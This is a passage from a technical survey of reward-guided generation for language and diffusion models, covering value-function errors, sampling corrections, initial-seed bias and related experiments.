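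Suppose the final scores are exact and Ŵ is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of W at every other prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for an output of n tokens, the walk then gets close to its long-run behaviour after about n² steps, times (1 + ε_V)⁴ and logarithmic factors. The walk spends similar amounts of time at every length, so only about one run in n ends at a finished output, and getting one takes about n³ steps in total. Making the walk pause longer at finished outputs reduces this to about n², which roughly matches the lower bound that Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved for such methods.

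With exact final scores, the a/b/c example with 10,000 letters satisfies this assumption for ε_V = 0.1. In this example, guidance ends up at a distance of about 0.98 from the target, while the walk can get arbitrarily close in polynomial time.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished output to save time, which they acknowledge can bias the result. With the four strings, the first finished output starts with "a" in 57% of runs. That is better than the 67% from guidance, but more steps can't improve it because the run has already ended.

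Unlike sequential Monte Carlo, the walk also depends on how values compare between lengths. If a rule that blocks c gives every allowed prefix a value of 1, the connections at each length have only two-thirds the total strength of those one letter earlier, so a walk on strings of 100 letters would almost never get far from the empty prefix. Multiplying each value by 2/3 for every letter still to come corrects this. Rohatgi and colleagues include an adjustable factor of this kind when they apply the walk to a blocking rule.

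A network rarely has a small error at every prefix, so they also prove a theorem for average errors. It assumes that at each length the ratios Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ both average at most 1 + ε_V over prefixes from the target, and it doesn't require exact final scores. After about n⁵/δ⁴ steps, all but a fraction δ of the target's probability lies on outputs that satisfy

target probability / walk's probability ≤ 48n(1 + ε_V)²/δ.

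This guarantee is much weaker than closeness to the target. For n = 100 and ε_V = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 58,000, so a typical good output could be that many times rarer than it is under the target. But the bound grows only in proportion to length, whereas the shortfall under guidance can grow exponentially. A program that draws many outputs and keeps the best can use this guarantee.

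Ordinary training may not meet even the average condition. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee when the only assumption is a small mean squared error in V̂, a small additive error in Ŵ, or a small average ratio error over texts from the base model. Each of these assumptions allows large errors on the rare prefixes that matter most to the target.

### Comparing complete drafts

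The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm corrects the choice between guided drafts without changing the drafts themselves. It multiplies the factors A(s)/Ŵ(s) at a draft's intermediate prefixes to get a correction weight u. It then generates a new guided draft and computes its weight u′. It switches to the new draft with probability u′/u, or always if this ratio exceeds 1, and otherwise keeps the old one. As these steps are repeated, the distribution of the current draft approaches the target distribution.

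For the four strings, u is 1/2 after a and 1 after b. The program therefore accepts a switch from a string starting with b to one starting with a only half the time, and accepts every other draft. When both kinds of string are equally common, switches in the two directions are equally likely. A switch from a to b has probability 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6, and a switch from b to a has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/6.

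The first draft starts with "a" 66.7% of the time. Each comparison cuts the excess over 50% to a third, so the figure falls to 55.6% after one comparison and 51.9% after two. After five, the excess is below 0.1 percentage points. Sequential Monte Carlo without guidance needs almost 190 particles for the same accuracy.

Zhu and Lu prove that each comparison multiplies the distance from the target by at most 1 − (1 + ε)^(−2T). With T = 100 steps and ε = 0.01, 32 comparisons are enough to guarantee a distance below 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the same guarantee requires almost 900 million comparisons.

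The method needs A(s), which a program usually can't compute when each step is a whole sentence. Zhu and Lu draw M candidate sentences, choose one with probability proportional to Ŵ, and use the candidates' average value in place of A(s). Although this average is an estimate, it doesn't bias the result, because they treat the random candidates as part of the draft in the proof. The program can compute the exact probability of each choice among the candidates, so the acceptance rule is exact for the draft and its candidates together. A rule that relied on separate estimates of A(s) would add a small error at each comparison, and reducing the total error would take many more samples.

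### Local errors and overall errors

The theorem for the backtracking walk has no factor that grows exponentially with length, even when every value may be wrong by 10%, whereas the bounds of Zhu and Lu do. Both results are correct because they measure error differently. Zhu and Lu's ε is a local error that compares Ŵ with the values one step later, while the ε_V of Rohatgi and colleagues is an overall error that compares Ŵ with the exact value W.

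Small local errors can compound into a large overall error. In the earlier example, errors of 1% put Ŵ(a) off by a factor of 2.7. Over 100 steps, local errors of 10% can put Ŵ off by a factor of almost 14,000. In the password example, no local error exceeds a factor of 2, but once the correct 20 digits are in place, W is 1,024 and Ŵ is still 1. The backtracking theorem would have to allow for this 1,024-fold error, and its number of steps grows with the fourth power of 1 + ε_V.

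A small overall error, by contrast, keeps the local errors small too. If Ŵ is within a factor of 1 + ε_g of W everywhere, no local error exceeds a factor of (1 + ε_g)². Zhu and Lu show that sequential Monte Carlo then needs only

N ≥ L⁶ · T · (1 + ε_g)⁶ / (2δ).

For overall errors of 10%, the factor (1 + ε_g)⁶ is 1.8 at any length. With L = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, about 57,000 particles are enough. The exponential factor disappears because the later values cancel. The expected total weight of a particle at prefix s, counted from its current weight onwards, is W(s)/Ŵ(old prefix), so errors in values after s do not affect it.

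Agreement between neighbouring values is therefore weak evidence that a correction will be computationally practical. A developer would learn more by comparing values with the scores of complete outputs, although this takes many completions when good outputs are rare.

### The score of the finished output

All the convergence proofs set Ŵ(y) to exp(r(y)/β) for each finished output y. In sequential Monte Carlo, this value is the only one left after the others cancel. In the backtracking walk, it sets the strength of a finished output's only connection. In Metropolis–Hastings, it affects A(s) at the last intermediate prefix and the choice of the last piece.

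If a program uses a learned score r̂(y) instead, all three methods converge to the proxy's target, p(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β), normalized. In the earlier variant of the four-string example, the final scores favour aa and ab by a factor of 2. The final weights in sequential Monte Carlo are then 2/2 and 1/1, which are equal, so reweighting has no effect. Metropolis–Hastings accepts every draft. Strings starting with a therefore keep a probability of 2/3, however long the program runs.

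The effect of errors in r̂ depends on β. If r̂ is never off by more than e, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2e/β), whatever the output's length. For e = 0.1, this factor is 1.2 at β = 1 but 7.4 at β = 0.1.

A program can give an exact score when it can check the goal itself, as with a format rule. In other tasks, the score is exact only for what the program measures. McCurdy and colleagues' parser always returns the same result for the same sentence, but it can misread a sentence. Adding particles then brings the output closer to the base model's distribution over sentences that the parser accepts, including any that don't contain the target construction.

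## Exact calculations for diffusion models

Text generation always starts from the same empty prefix, but a diffusion model starts from random noise, which may already influence the result. Guidance for diffusion models also usually follows the gradient of a value function, because there are infinitely many possible next states to compare. Both features can change the final distribution even when the outcome reward is exact. For Gaussian base distributions, short formulas give the size of the change.

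### Guidance as a push along the slope

Let time t run from 0, where the state is pure noise, to 1, where the output is finished. In a short step of length Δ, the base model draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean x + b(x, t)Δ and variance σ(t)²Δ. The drift b comes from the trained network, and σ is the noise schedule. Exact guidance multiplies the probability density of each possible next state by exp(V/β), where V is the soft value. Over such a short step V is almost a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its mean without changing its width. The guided mean is

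x + b(x, t)Δ + σ(t)² · ∇V(x, t)/β · Δ.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the soft value rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The push is proportional to σ² because guidance can only shift probability among the steps that the noise makes possible. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule and presents it as a standard result of control theory.

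Dandapanthula and Boffi use a version without random steps, in which the state follows a smooth path from its starting noise. When the values are exact, half the push gives the same distribution. The schedule σ still sets the strength of the push and defines the random completions that V averages over.

### The bias from the starting noise

Call the starting noise X₀ the seed. For a given seed, exact guidance produces the output y with probability p(y | X₀) · exp([r(y) − V(X₀)]/β), which is the correct target for that seed. But the program still draws the seed itself from the original noise distribution. Seed and output together therefore have probability

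p(X₀, y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−V(X₀)/β).

The last factor distorts the result. For text it is a constant, since all outputs share one starting point. For a diffusion model it is smaller for better seeds, so their outputs appear too rarely. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. (They write the factor as exp(V(X₀, 0)), without the minus sign, because their V is a cost.)

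Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same problem. It maximizes the reward minus the KL divergence between the tuned model's paths and the base model's paths from the same seed. The unwanted factor is part of the exact optimum of this objective, so better training can't remove it.

Suppose there are two equally likely seeds, and each always leads to its own distinct output. The outputs have rewards of 0 and log 9, and β is 1. Their weights are 1 and 9, so the target probabilities are 10% and 90%. But each seed's soft value equals the reward of its only output, so exp(r − V) is 1 for both, and each output keeps its original probability of 50%.

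The bias is smaller if the seed influences the output without determining it. Suppose one seed leads to the better output with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Exact guidance raises these probabilities to 0.69 and 0.97, so the better output appears in 83% of runs. If both seeds lead to the better output with probability 0.5, guidance makes it appear in the full 90% of runs.

A program could also correct the choice of seed by drawing each seed with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(V(X₀)/β). In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, it would pick the better seed 74% of the time, which again gives 90%. According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, earlier work did this but had to train a second generative model to produce the seeds.

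### Making the output independent of the seed

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead choose a noise schedule that erases the seed's influence. A program can add more or less noise during generation without changing the base model's distribution of outputs, provided that it adjusts the drift to compensate. When the noisy state is the mixture (1 − t) · noise + t · image, their memoryless schedule is

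σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

The noise is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain why the optimum under this schedule is the target distribution. The schedule exactly reverses the random process that turns images into noise, and that process ends in noise that contains no information about the image. The seed and output are therefore independent, so all seeds have the same soft value and the unwanted factor becomes a constant.

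A model tuned with the memoryless schedule can generate with any amount of noise, including none. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that no other schedule allows this, and *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that a model trained with any other schedule must also generate with that schedule. Without noise, each seed again determines its output, but the tuned model maps more seeds to good outputs.

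The very large early noise is hard to simulate. At t = 0.02, σ² is 98, so one of 50 equal steps adds noise with a variance of 1.96. That is almost twice the variance of the seed, and the drift has to cancel the excess. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the schedule as unstable near t = 0 and say that practitioners use other schedules for this reason.

They also calculate the resulting bias for Gaussians. For a base distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward −(x − 3)² and β = 1, the target has mean 2 and variance 0.33. If the seed accounts for half of the output's variance, guidance with exact soft values gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.38. The outputs are too close to the base model and too spread out. In this setting, no schedule reaches the target if it leaves some dependence on the seed.

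### Accepting some bias for easier training

*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the memoryless σ² by a constant between 0 and 1 and proves that the seed and the output are still independent. The proof depends on the noise still being infinite at t = 0, where a real program can't start. For the Gaussian base distribution above, starting at t = 0.01 leaves a correlation of 0.01 between the first state and the output, and halving σ² raises this to 0.10. The model also loses the guarantee that it can generate correctly with any other amount of noise.

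In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tune the model without noise. They replace the KL penalty with a penalty on changes to the model's velocity, the direction and speed at which it moves the state. This lets the outputs change even though each seed has only one path. They acknowledge that the result is not the target distribution, but say training converges much faster without the large early noise.

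In their own comparison, the noise seems to matter less than which steps they train. On the image generator SiT, models tuned over all 50 steps scored 0.290 without noise and 0.279 with it on the human-preference reward used for training. Models tuned over only the last 10 steps scored 0.316 without noise and 0.319 with it. Such scores also don't measure distance from the target, because a model can exceed the target's average reward by moving too far from the base model.

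Beyler and Bach keep the memoryless schedule but question the target. In their example, the base distribution has two equally likely modes of different widths, centred on the same line, and the reward is higher near that line. If the modes have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 and 1/β is 3, the narrower mode's probability rises from 50% to 60% under the target, however far apart the modes are. A user who only wants to refine details may not want this shift. Beyler and Bach therefore penalise changes more heavily early in generation, when a model settles coarse features, and less heavily later. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, this kept the modes better balanced for a given gain in reward. The result differs from p\* by design, so distance from p\* would be the wrong measure of success.

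### Guidance from a single completion

Even with independent seeds, a program still needs the soft value. The plug-in estimate draws k completions y₁, …, y_k of the current state and uses

V̂ = β log [(exp(r(y₁)/β) + … + exp(r(y_k)/β))/k].

With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so V̂ = r(y₁). Over fine steps, the random variation in its slope averages out, leaving the average slope, which for a smooth reward is the slope of the average value, E[r(y) | x]. One-sample guidance therefore follows the average value, although it is meant to follow the soft value.

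In the Gaussian example, suppose the completions of a state have mean m and variance v. The two values are

- average value: −(m − 3)² − v
- soft value: −(m − 3)²/(1 + 2v) − ½ log(1 + 2v)

Since v depends on the time but not on the state, the slope of the average value is exactly 1 + 2v times that of the soft value. One-sample guidance therefore pushes three times as hard as exact guidance at the start, when v is 1, and twice as hard halfway through, when v is 0.5. It is correct only at the end, when v is 0. Exact guidance pushes less while the completions are still spread out, because later guidance can choose among them.

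With one random completion per step, the outputs have mean 3.23 and variance 0.14, while the target has mean 2 and variance 0.33. The output mean is above 3, the point where the reward is highest. This can happen because the random completions used for the estimate tend to end closer to 0 than the smooth path that the program follows. Halfway through, a state of 2.12 would reach 3 without further guidance, but random completions from that state average only 2.12, so guidance keeps pushing it higher.

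The average reward is −0.19, much better than the target's −1.33. But the KL-regularized objective is −5.97 when it could be −3.55, because the outputs are very unusual for the base model. Judged by reward alone, the less accurate method would seem to work better.

The error is small at a weaker reward scale. With 1/β = 0.1, exact guidance gives a mean of 0.50 and one-sample guidance gives 0.56. The one-sample mean passes the reward's peak when the base variance divided by β exceeds about 0.85.

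### Damping the reward

Since the excess factor is known in this case, a program can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi write λ for 1/β and replace it at each step with

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), where v_t = s²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²s²)

and s² is the variance of the base distribution. In the example, λ_t rises from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 halfway through and 1 at the end. One completion per step is then enough to reach the target exactly.

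Neither reducing the reward scale by a constant factor nor reducing the noise works as well. Reducing the noise makes the sample depend on the seed, which weakens the guidance and partly offsets the excess push. But each method has only one number to adjust, and the setting that corrects the mean leaves the variance wrong. The table gives the results from Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas.

| Guidance | Mean | Variance |
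|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Exact (the target) | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Exact soft values, seed accounts for half the variance | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| One completion | 3.23 | 0.14 |
| One completion, reward scale cut to 0.44 throughout | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| One completion, seed accounts for 26% of the variance | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| One completion, damped | 2.00 | 0.33 |

### Why more completions help so slowly

At the start of generation, the completions follow the base distribution whatever the seed. The push then depends on the distance between the reward's peak and the reward-weighted average of the completions. With unlimited completions, this average is 2, which is 1 away from the peak. A single completion averages 0, which is 3 away. With eight completions, the weighted average can't exceed the largest one, which averages 1.42, so the push is still at least 58% too strong on average.

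If the peak were at 10, the correct weighted average would be 6.67. The largest of k draws from this distribution averages at most √(2 log k), so a program would need at least 4.5 billion completions for the largest to average 6.67.

Dandapanthula and Boffi turn this argument into a theorem about the final outputs. For a Gaussian base distribution and this kind of reward, the outputs with k completions differ from those with one by at most a constant times √(log k). Squaring the number of completions, say from 8 to 64, raises this limit by only 41%, and the actual improvement may be smaller than the limit.

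### Choosing between two modes

Plug-in guidance can also fail in ways other than pushing too hard. In another example from Dandapanthula and Boffi, the base distribution has two equal humps, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 for outputs on the right and −R for outputs on the left. The target distribution puts a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)) of its probability on the right, which is 90% for R = log 9 and β = 1.

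This reward is flat except for the jump at zero, so its slope at each completion is zero. The push is therefore also zero for any finite number of completions. Half of the outputs end up on the right, just as without guidance, however large R is.

Best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, returns an output from the right-hand hump with probability 1 − 2^(−n). This is 87.5% for three outputs and 93.8% for four. The probability doesn't depend on R or β, so best-of-n can match the target only if n happens to give the right probability for their values. If n is larger than that, best-of-n chooses the right-hand hump more often than the target does.

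The failure of guidance here comes from the way the program estimates the slope. The soft value itself rises smoothly from left to right, because moving the state to the right improves the odds of ending there. *VaLoP* derives a formula for the slope of the average value that needs no slope of the reward:

∇M(x) = t/(1 − t)² · Cov[y, r(y) | x].

The covariance measures whether completions further to the right have higher rewards. A program could estimate the covariance from several completions, and the estimate would reveal the jump. Methods that compare the values of several candidate states could also detect the jump.

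Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that one-sample guidance also neglects distant modes when the reward is smooth, because a completion typically stays in the hump nearest to the current state. This argument is convincing for the later part of generation, but early on a completion can still end in either hump, and the average value depends on how likely each one is. With a smooth reward, one-sample guidance should therefore favour the better hump somewhat, though generally not by the amount the target requires. If the smooth reward were nearly a jump, this preference would come from rare completions that land on the steep part and cause very large pushes.

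### Scoring only the predicted mean

Many programs score the network's averaged guess at the clean output instead of generating random completions. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates this into two approximations. The program replaces the soft value with the average reward, then replaces that with the reward of the average output.

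In the Gaussian example, the second replacement adds no further error. The score of the mean is −(m − 3)², which has the same slope as the average value, so the outputs again have mean 3.23 and variance 0.14.

In general, *VaLoP* gives the additional error in the slope as

−t/(1 − t)² · Cov[y, r(y) − r̄(y) | x],

where r̄ is the straight-line approximation to the reward at the predicted mean. The error is zero for a linear reward. For a smooth reward it disappears towards the end of generation, when the completions lie close together. It can be large early on, when the completions fall into separate groups.

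Suppose an output y is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and the reward is y². Both outputs have a reward of 1, so guidance should change nothing. But the predicted mean starts at 0.4, where the reward function equals only 0.16, and this value rises as the mean moves towards 1. Guidance therefore produces the more common output too often. Measuring the reward of finished outputs won't detect this error, because that reward is always 1.

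Training a network to predict the reward from the noisy state avoids the blurred mean but can introduce a different error. *VaLoP* shows that such a network learns the covariance between output and reward in its training data. If those data differ from what the generator produces, the network's slope is wrong. The mismatch matters most at high noise, where sampling determines which mode the output will reach. In a test on a two-dimensional mixture, the rewarded mode was too rare in the value network's training data, and guidance with that network produced the mode too rarely. Guidance by the predicted mean instead squeezed the outputs towards the mode's centre.

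Yu and colleagues bound the total error from adding the gradients of several rewards. One term in the bound grows as the gradients' directions diverge. Another comes from keeping the seed distribution fixed and assuming that each output still comes from the same seeds as before. This second error is related to the initial value bias.

### Other rewards and base distributions

With a Gaussian base distribution, the error in one-sample guidance depends on how the reward curves. For a linear reward, the average and soft values have the same slope, so there is no error. For a reward that curves upwards, the guidance is too weak. With the reward x²/4, β = 1 and a base variance of 1, the target has a variance of 2, but one-sample guidance reaches only 1.65, and damping would increase this error. The guidance is too strong in the main example because the reward there curves downwards, as a reward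 with a single smooth peak does near the peak.

The damping formula also assumes that the remaining spread v depends only on time, which is true for Gaussians. For images, v can also depend on the state. One noisy image may already determine the scene while another still allows several, so no single schedule can be right for both. Dandapanthula and Boffi suggest tuning s, and tried this on a checkerboard distribution and the image generator FLUX.1.

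These calculations also use the exact drift of the base model. In practice, a network only approximates the drift, and guidance may push the state into regions with little training data. The Gaussian formulas can't show how this error combines with the error in the value, or how large the bias would be for a learned reward model, whose slope can change abruptly between similar images.

### Why exact guidance is often out of reach

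Better estimates can't always remove these errors with a reasonable amount of computation. Moitra and colleagues proved that a program that could quickly compute accurate slopes of the soft value for every reward that penalizes the square of a weighted sum could also solve the partition problem. Some approximation is therefore probably unavoidable in the worst case. The reward −(x − 3)² curves downwards in the same way, but it is easy to handle when the base distribution is Gaussian.

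Rewarding the square instead of penalizing it makes the task tractable. If z is a weighted sum of the coordinates and g is a standard Gaussian variable, then

exp(z²/2) = E[exp(gz)].

The target for the reward z²/2 is therefore a mixture of targets for the linear rewards gz, and programs can sample those efficiently. Moitra and colleagues first draw g from a reweighted distribution and then sample from the target for gz. The computation grows exponentially with the number of squared sums, and the problem becomes intractable again if that number is unlimited.

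Moitra and colleagues later extended this idea to convex rewards, which curve upwards or are straight, that depend on only a few weighted sums. Their program covers the reward with linear pieces, samples from the resulting mixture and rejects some of the draws to correct the difference. For k sums, it needs at most (1 + 4LR)^k pieces, where L limits the steepness of the reward and R limits the range of the sums. With L = 1 and R = 2, this bound is 9 for one sum and 59,049 for five. Both papers assume an exact base network and leave open how errors in it would affect the result.

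Concave rewards, which curve downwards, are hard to handle only because of the KL penalty. If the penalty is instead the Wasserstein distance with a squared-distance cost, finding where to move each base output is a standard optimization problem that can be solved efficiently. A user with such a reward may therefore have to choose between approximating the KL target and accurately sampling a different one.

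## Experiments on text and image generators

Measuring how far a guided model's outputs are from the target requires knowing the target, which is feasible only for small problems. Tests on larger models usually measure the reward or the share of correct answers instead. Both can improve while the outputs move further from the target, as happened with one-sample guidance in the Gaussian example. None of the experiments below retrain the generator.

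### Small tests with a known target

In the a/b/c task, the target makes all strings without c equally likely. The earlier analysis used an error written by hand, but Rohatgi and colleagues also trained value networks for this task, on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 completions from the base model. They compared step-by-step guidance with their backtracking walk on strings of five to ten letters. Both methods had the exact score for the finished string, so they returned only valid strings. For each length, the experimenters drew ten times as many strings as there are valid ones and calculated the KL divergence from the target. The walk came closer to the target than guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. (Even a perfect sampler would show a divergence of about 0.05 here, because ten draws per string leave some random variation.)

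Errors in the values also made the walk slower. When the networks were trained on many completions, the number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but it could grow considerably faster when they were trained on few.

In the check-digit task, a network can judge a block of digits only after the block is complete. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how long each method took to find a successful output, stopping any attempt after a minute. Except at the earliest stages of training, the walk was faster than guidance, and the ratio of guidance's time to the walk's grew with the number of blocks. Guidance restarts when it reaches a dead end, so in this test the late information slows it down rather than causing failed outputs.

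For continuous outputs, Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small network to generate points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was highest at one location and fell off smoothly around it, and β was 0.1. They could sample the target exactly by drawing points from the board and discarding most of those with low rewards. Over 5,000 points per method, the total variance of the two coordinates was 0.46 for the target, 1.93 for one-sample guidance and 1.40 for guidance with eight completions, so the extra completions closed only about a third of the gap.

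This error is the opposite of the one in the Gaussian example, where one-sample guidance produced outputs that were too close together. On the checkerboard, the main task is to choose the right squares. A completion usually lands near the current point, and the reward is almost flat far from the peak, so it provides little direction for guidance. Total variance doesn't distinguish this failure from excessive narrowing within a square, and the two could cancel, so a method that matched 0.46 might still have the wrong distribution.

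Dandapanthula and Boffi simulated 1,000 trials of their two-hump example. The best of four guided outputs was in the right-hand hump in 93.1% of trials, close to the predicted 93.8%.

### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

Language models have too many possible outputs for an experimenter to compare every probability, but the experimenter can instead compare a few features of the outputs with those of samples from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues did this on two tasks from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025). In one, a model completes a string of balanced brackets, and in the other it writes a valid test for a short Python function.

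Botta and colleagues mainly wanted to produce one valid output. Their backtracking method erases the last few tokens after a failed check and replaces them with the base model's most likely ones. This can produce valid outputs efficiently, but it isn't designed to keep their relative frequencies right.

For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. They then gave it prefixes that were unusual in this training data, which it completed correctly only 1% to 10% of the time. For each of 12 prefixes, they trained value networks on completions from the base model and compared the positions of opening brackets in the guided outputs with those in the target. Both methods again had an exact check at the end.

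The average error in these positions was 0.39 for step-by-step guidance and 0.25 for the backtracking walk, and the walk had the lower error for every opening. The walk took an average of 416 steps per string, compared with 604 for writing complete strings with the base model and discarding the invalid ones, a method that samples the target exactly. For these openings, using the learned values therefore took about 30% fewer steps but gave a biased result. The reduction would be much larger on tasks where valid outputs are rarer.

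Some of the remaining error probably comes from stopping the walk at the first finished string, but running it longer could cancel out the saving. A faster version of the walk, which reverses direction less often, had about the same error as ordinary guidance.

The Python task used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model, and each test case contained a list. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without. This difference is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Rohatgi and colleagues propose that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which would bias guidance towards the easier ones. Backtracking did no better on the types of object in the lists. About 37% of the lists were distinct with either method, which is less diverse than the target.

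Another experiment used a hand-written rule in place of a trained network. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter *e*, which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. Blocking every token that contains an *e* always keeps the letter out, but in one story someone wants to buy "two hamburgars". This rule lets the model start a word that it can't finish correctly without an *e*.

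The backtracking walk can delete such a beginning. Across a broad range of settings, GPT-4o-mini rated the walk's stories as more coherent in pairwise comparisons. A larger Qwen model also gave them higher probabilities. Both results fit the theory, since the target keeps the base model's relative probabilities among stories without *e*, but neither measures how close the walk came to that target.

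### Choosing the highest-scoring token

A search can use a value network more aggressively than guidance does by drawing several candidate tokens at each position and always keeping the one with the highest value. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on one bracket opening, without an exact check at the end. The table gives the results for 3,000 completions per method.

| Method | Correct completions | Different correct strings |
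|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 58.0% | 132 |
| Backtracking walk | 93.2% | 137 |
| Best of 2 tokens | 38.1% | 109 |
| Best of 4 tokens | 86.8% | 79 |
| Best of 8 tokens | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 16 tokens | 96.4% | 3 |
| Best of 32 tokens | 92.6% | 1 |

With 32 candidates, almost 2,800 of the 3,000 completions were copies of the same string. Judged only by accuracy, this search would look about as good as the backtracking walk, which produced 137 different correct strings.

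Accuracy also fell once the search considered more than eight candidates, probably because of errors in the values. If the network gave the exact probability that the base model would complete a string correctly, the best next token would always have at least as high a probability as the current prefix. A search that kept choosing it would therefore end with a correct string. With an imperfect network, more candidates also give the search more chances to find a token that the network overrates. The test covers only one opening and one set of trained networks, so we can't infer from it how often extra search lowers accuracy.

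The number of different strings reveals an extreme collapse that accuracy misses. It doesn't measure distance from the target either, because a method could produce many strings in the wrong proportions.

### Average and soft values on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues compared guidance by average values with guidance by soft values on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. A value network with about 1 billion parameters guided a language model with 8 billion, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of single answers and the KL divergence from the base model.

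| Model and problems | Accuracy, unguided | Accuracy, average value | Accuracy, soft value | KL, average value | KL, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Soft-value guidance had higher accuracy and a smaller divergence in every row. The differences in accuracy are small. For Llama 3.1 on MATH, the difference of 1.4 percentage points is about seven of the 500 test problems. The differences in divergence are much larger, and comparing only accuracy would not have shown them.

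The larger divergence may arise because average-value guidance gives too much weight to differences between options that are likely to succeed. At β = 0.1, predicting a 60% chance of success instead of the true 50% multiplies an option's weight by 2.7 under average-value guidance and by 1.2 under soft-value guidance. Small prediction errors among fairly good options can therefore move the model far from its usual text without making the answer more likely to be right. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the divergence of average-value guidance grew quickly as they lowered β, until the guided model was less accurate than the unguided one.

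The two methods may have differed in more than the quantity they predict. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier average-value methods minimize squared error on a fixed set of base-model texts, while their own method collects data under guidance and learns the distribution of rewards. In separate tests of the soft-value method on validation problems, a second round of data collection raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. Learning the distribution instead of minimizing squared error raised it by 0.9 and 2.0 points. If the average-value networks lacked these features, that alone could explain the gap in accuracy.

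Soft-value guidance also seems to have produced a distribution far from its target. At the default β = 0.1, its KL-regularized objective for Llama 3.1 on MATH is 0.467 − 0.1 · 8.69 ≈ −0.40, if the reported divergence covers the whole solution. The unguided model has zero divergence, so its objective is 0.44. The target's objective is at least as high, so by the earlier formula for the shortfall, the guided model's KL divergence from the target is at least (0.44 + 0.40)/0.1 ≈ 8.4. The calculation is approximate because the models sampled with a temperature of 0.8 and a cutoff for unlikely tokens, but the guided model's objective is lower than the unguided model's in all four rows.

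The accuracy of 46.7% also looks low for this target. At β = 0.1, exact guidance would solve a problem 96% of the time even if the base model solved it only once in 1,000 attempts. The most common of eight unguided answers was correct for 57% of the MATH problems, so the base model must have solved each of these at least once in eight attempts. Exact guidance should therefore reach an accuracy of at least about 57%. The learned values improved the answers, but by less than exact values would.

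On a simpler task, the choice between average and soft values made little difference. Zhou and colleagues gave a language model a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. The model had learned to pick a branch at random and follow it, so with five branches it was right 20% of the time. Guiding it with either kind of value raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Only the choice of branch matters in this task, and both kinds of value rank the branches in the same order.

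### Training values on guided outputs

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) alternate between generation and training, as Zhou and colleagues do, to keep the values accurate for the prefixes that guidance produces. They first sample four completions per prompt from the base model, score them with a reward model, and train a network to predict the final score from each prefix. The network then guides the model as it writes new completions, which become the training data for the next version of the network. Their experiments used two rounds of training.

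The resulting guidance earned higher rewards than earlier methods on summarization, dialogue and instruction following. For dialogue, GPT-4 chose the guided answers over the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues included this test as a check against answers that merely exploit the reward model. They also measured KL divergence from the base model, which makes the comparison of methods more informative than reward alone.

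The second round trains the network on the rewards of completions generated by the guided model, so it no longer estimates how well the base model would finish a prefix. In the tree example with β = 0.1, the average value of the right branch rises from 0.05 to 0.999 once guidance also steers the ending, so the retrained network would correctly favour this branch.

But the soft value of the branch is only 0.70. It is lower than the average reward of guided completions because it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model after the fork. Retraining can therefore correct a reversed choice and still push the model past the target.

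The method of Zhou and colleagues avoids this change. The guided model writes the beginning of each training text, and the unguided base model finishes it. The network trains on prefixes that guidance reaches, but its labels still describe base-model completions, as the soft value requires. The second-round gain of about one percentage point came from this procedure, and further rounds brought no major improvement. We can't infer from this gain how much of the improvement from Liu and colleagues' procedure comes from better coverage of prefixes and how much comes from the change of labels.

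### Accurate predictions that fail to rank

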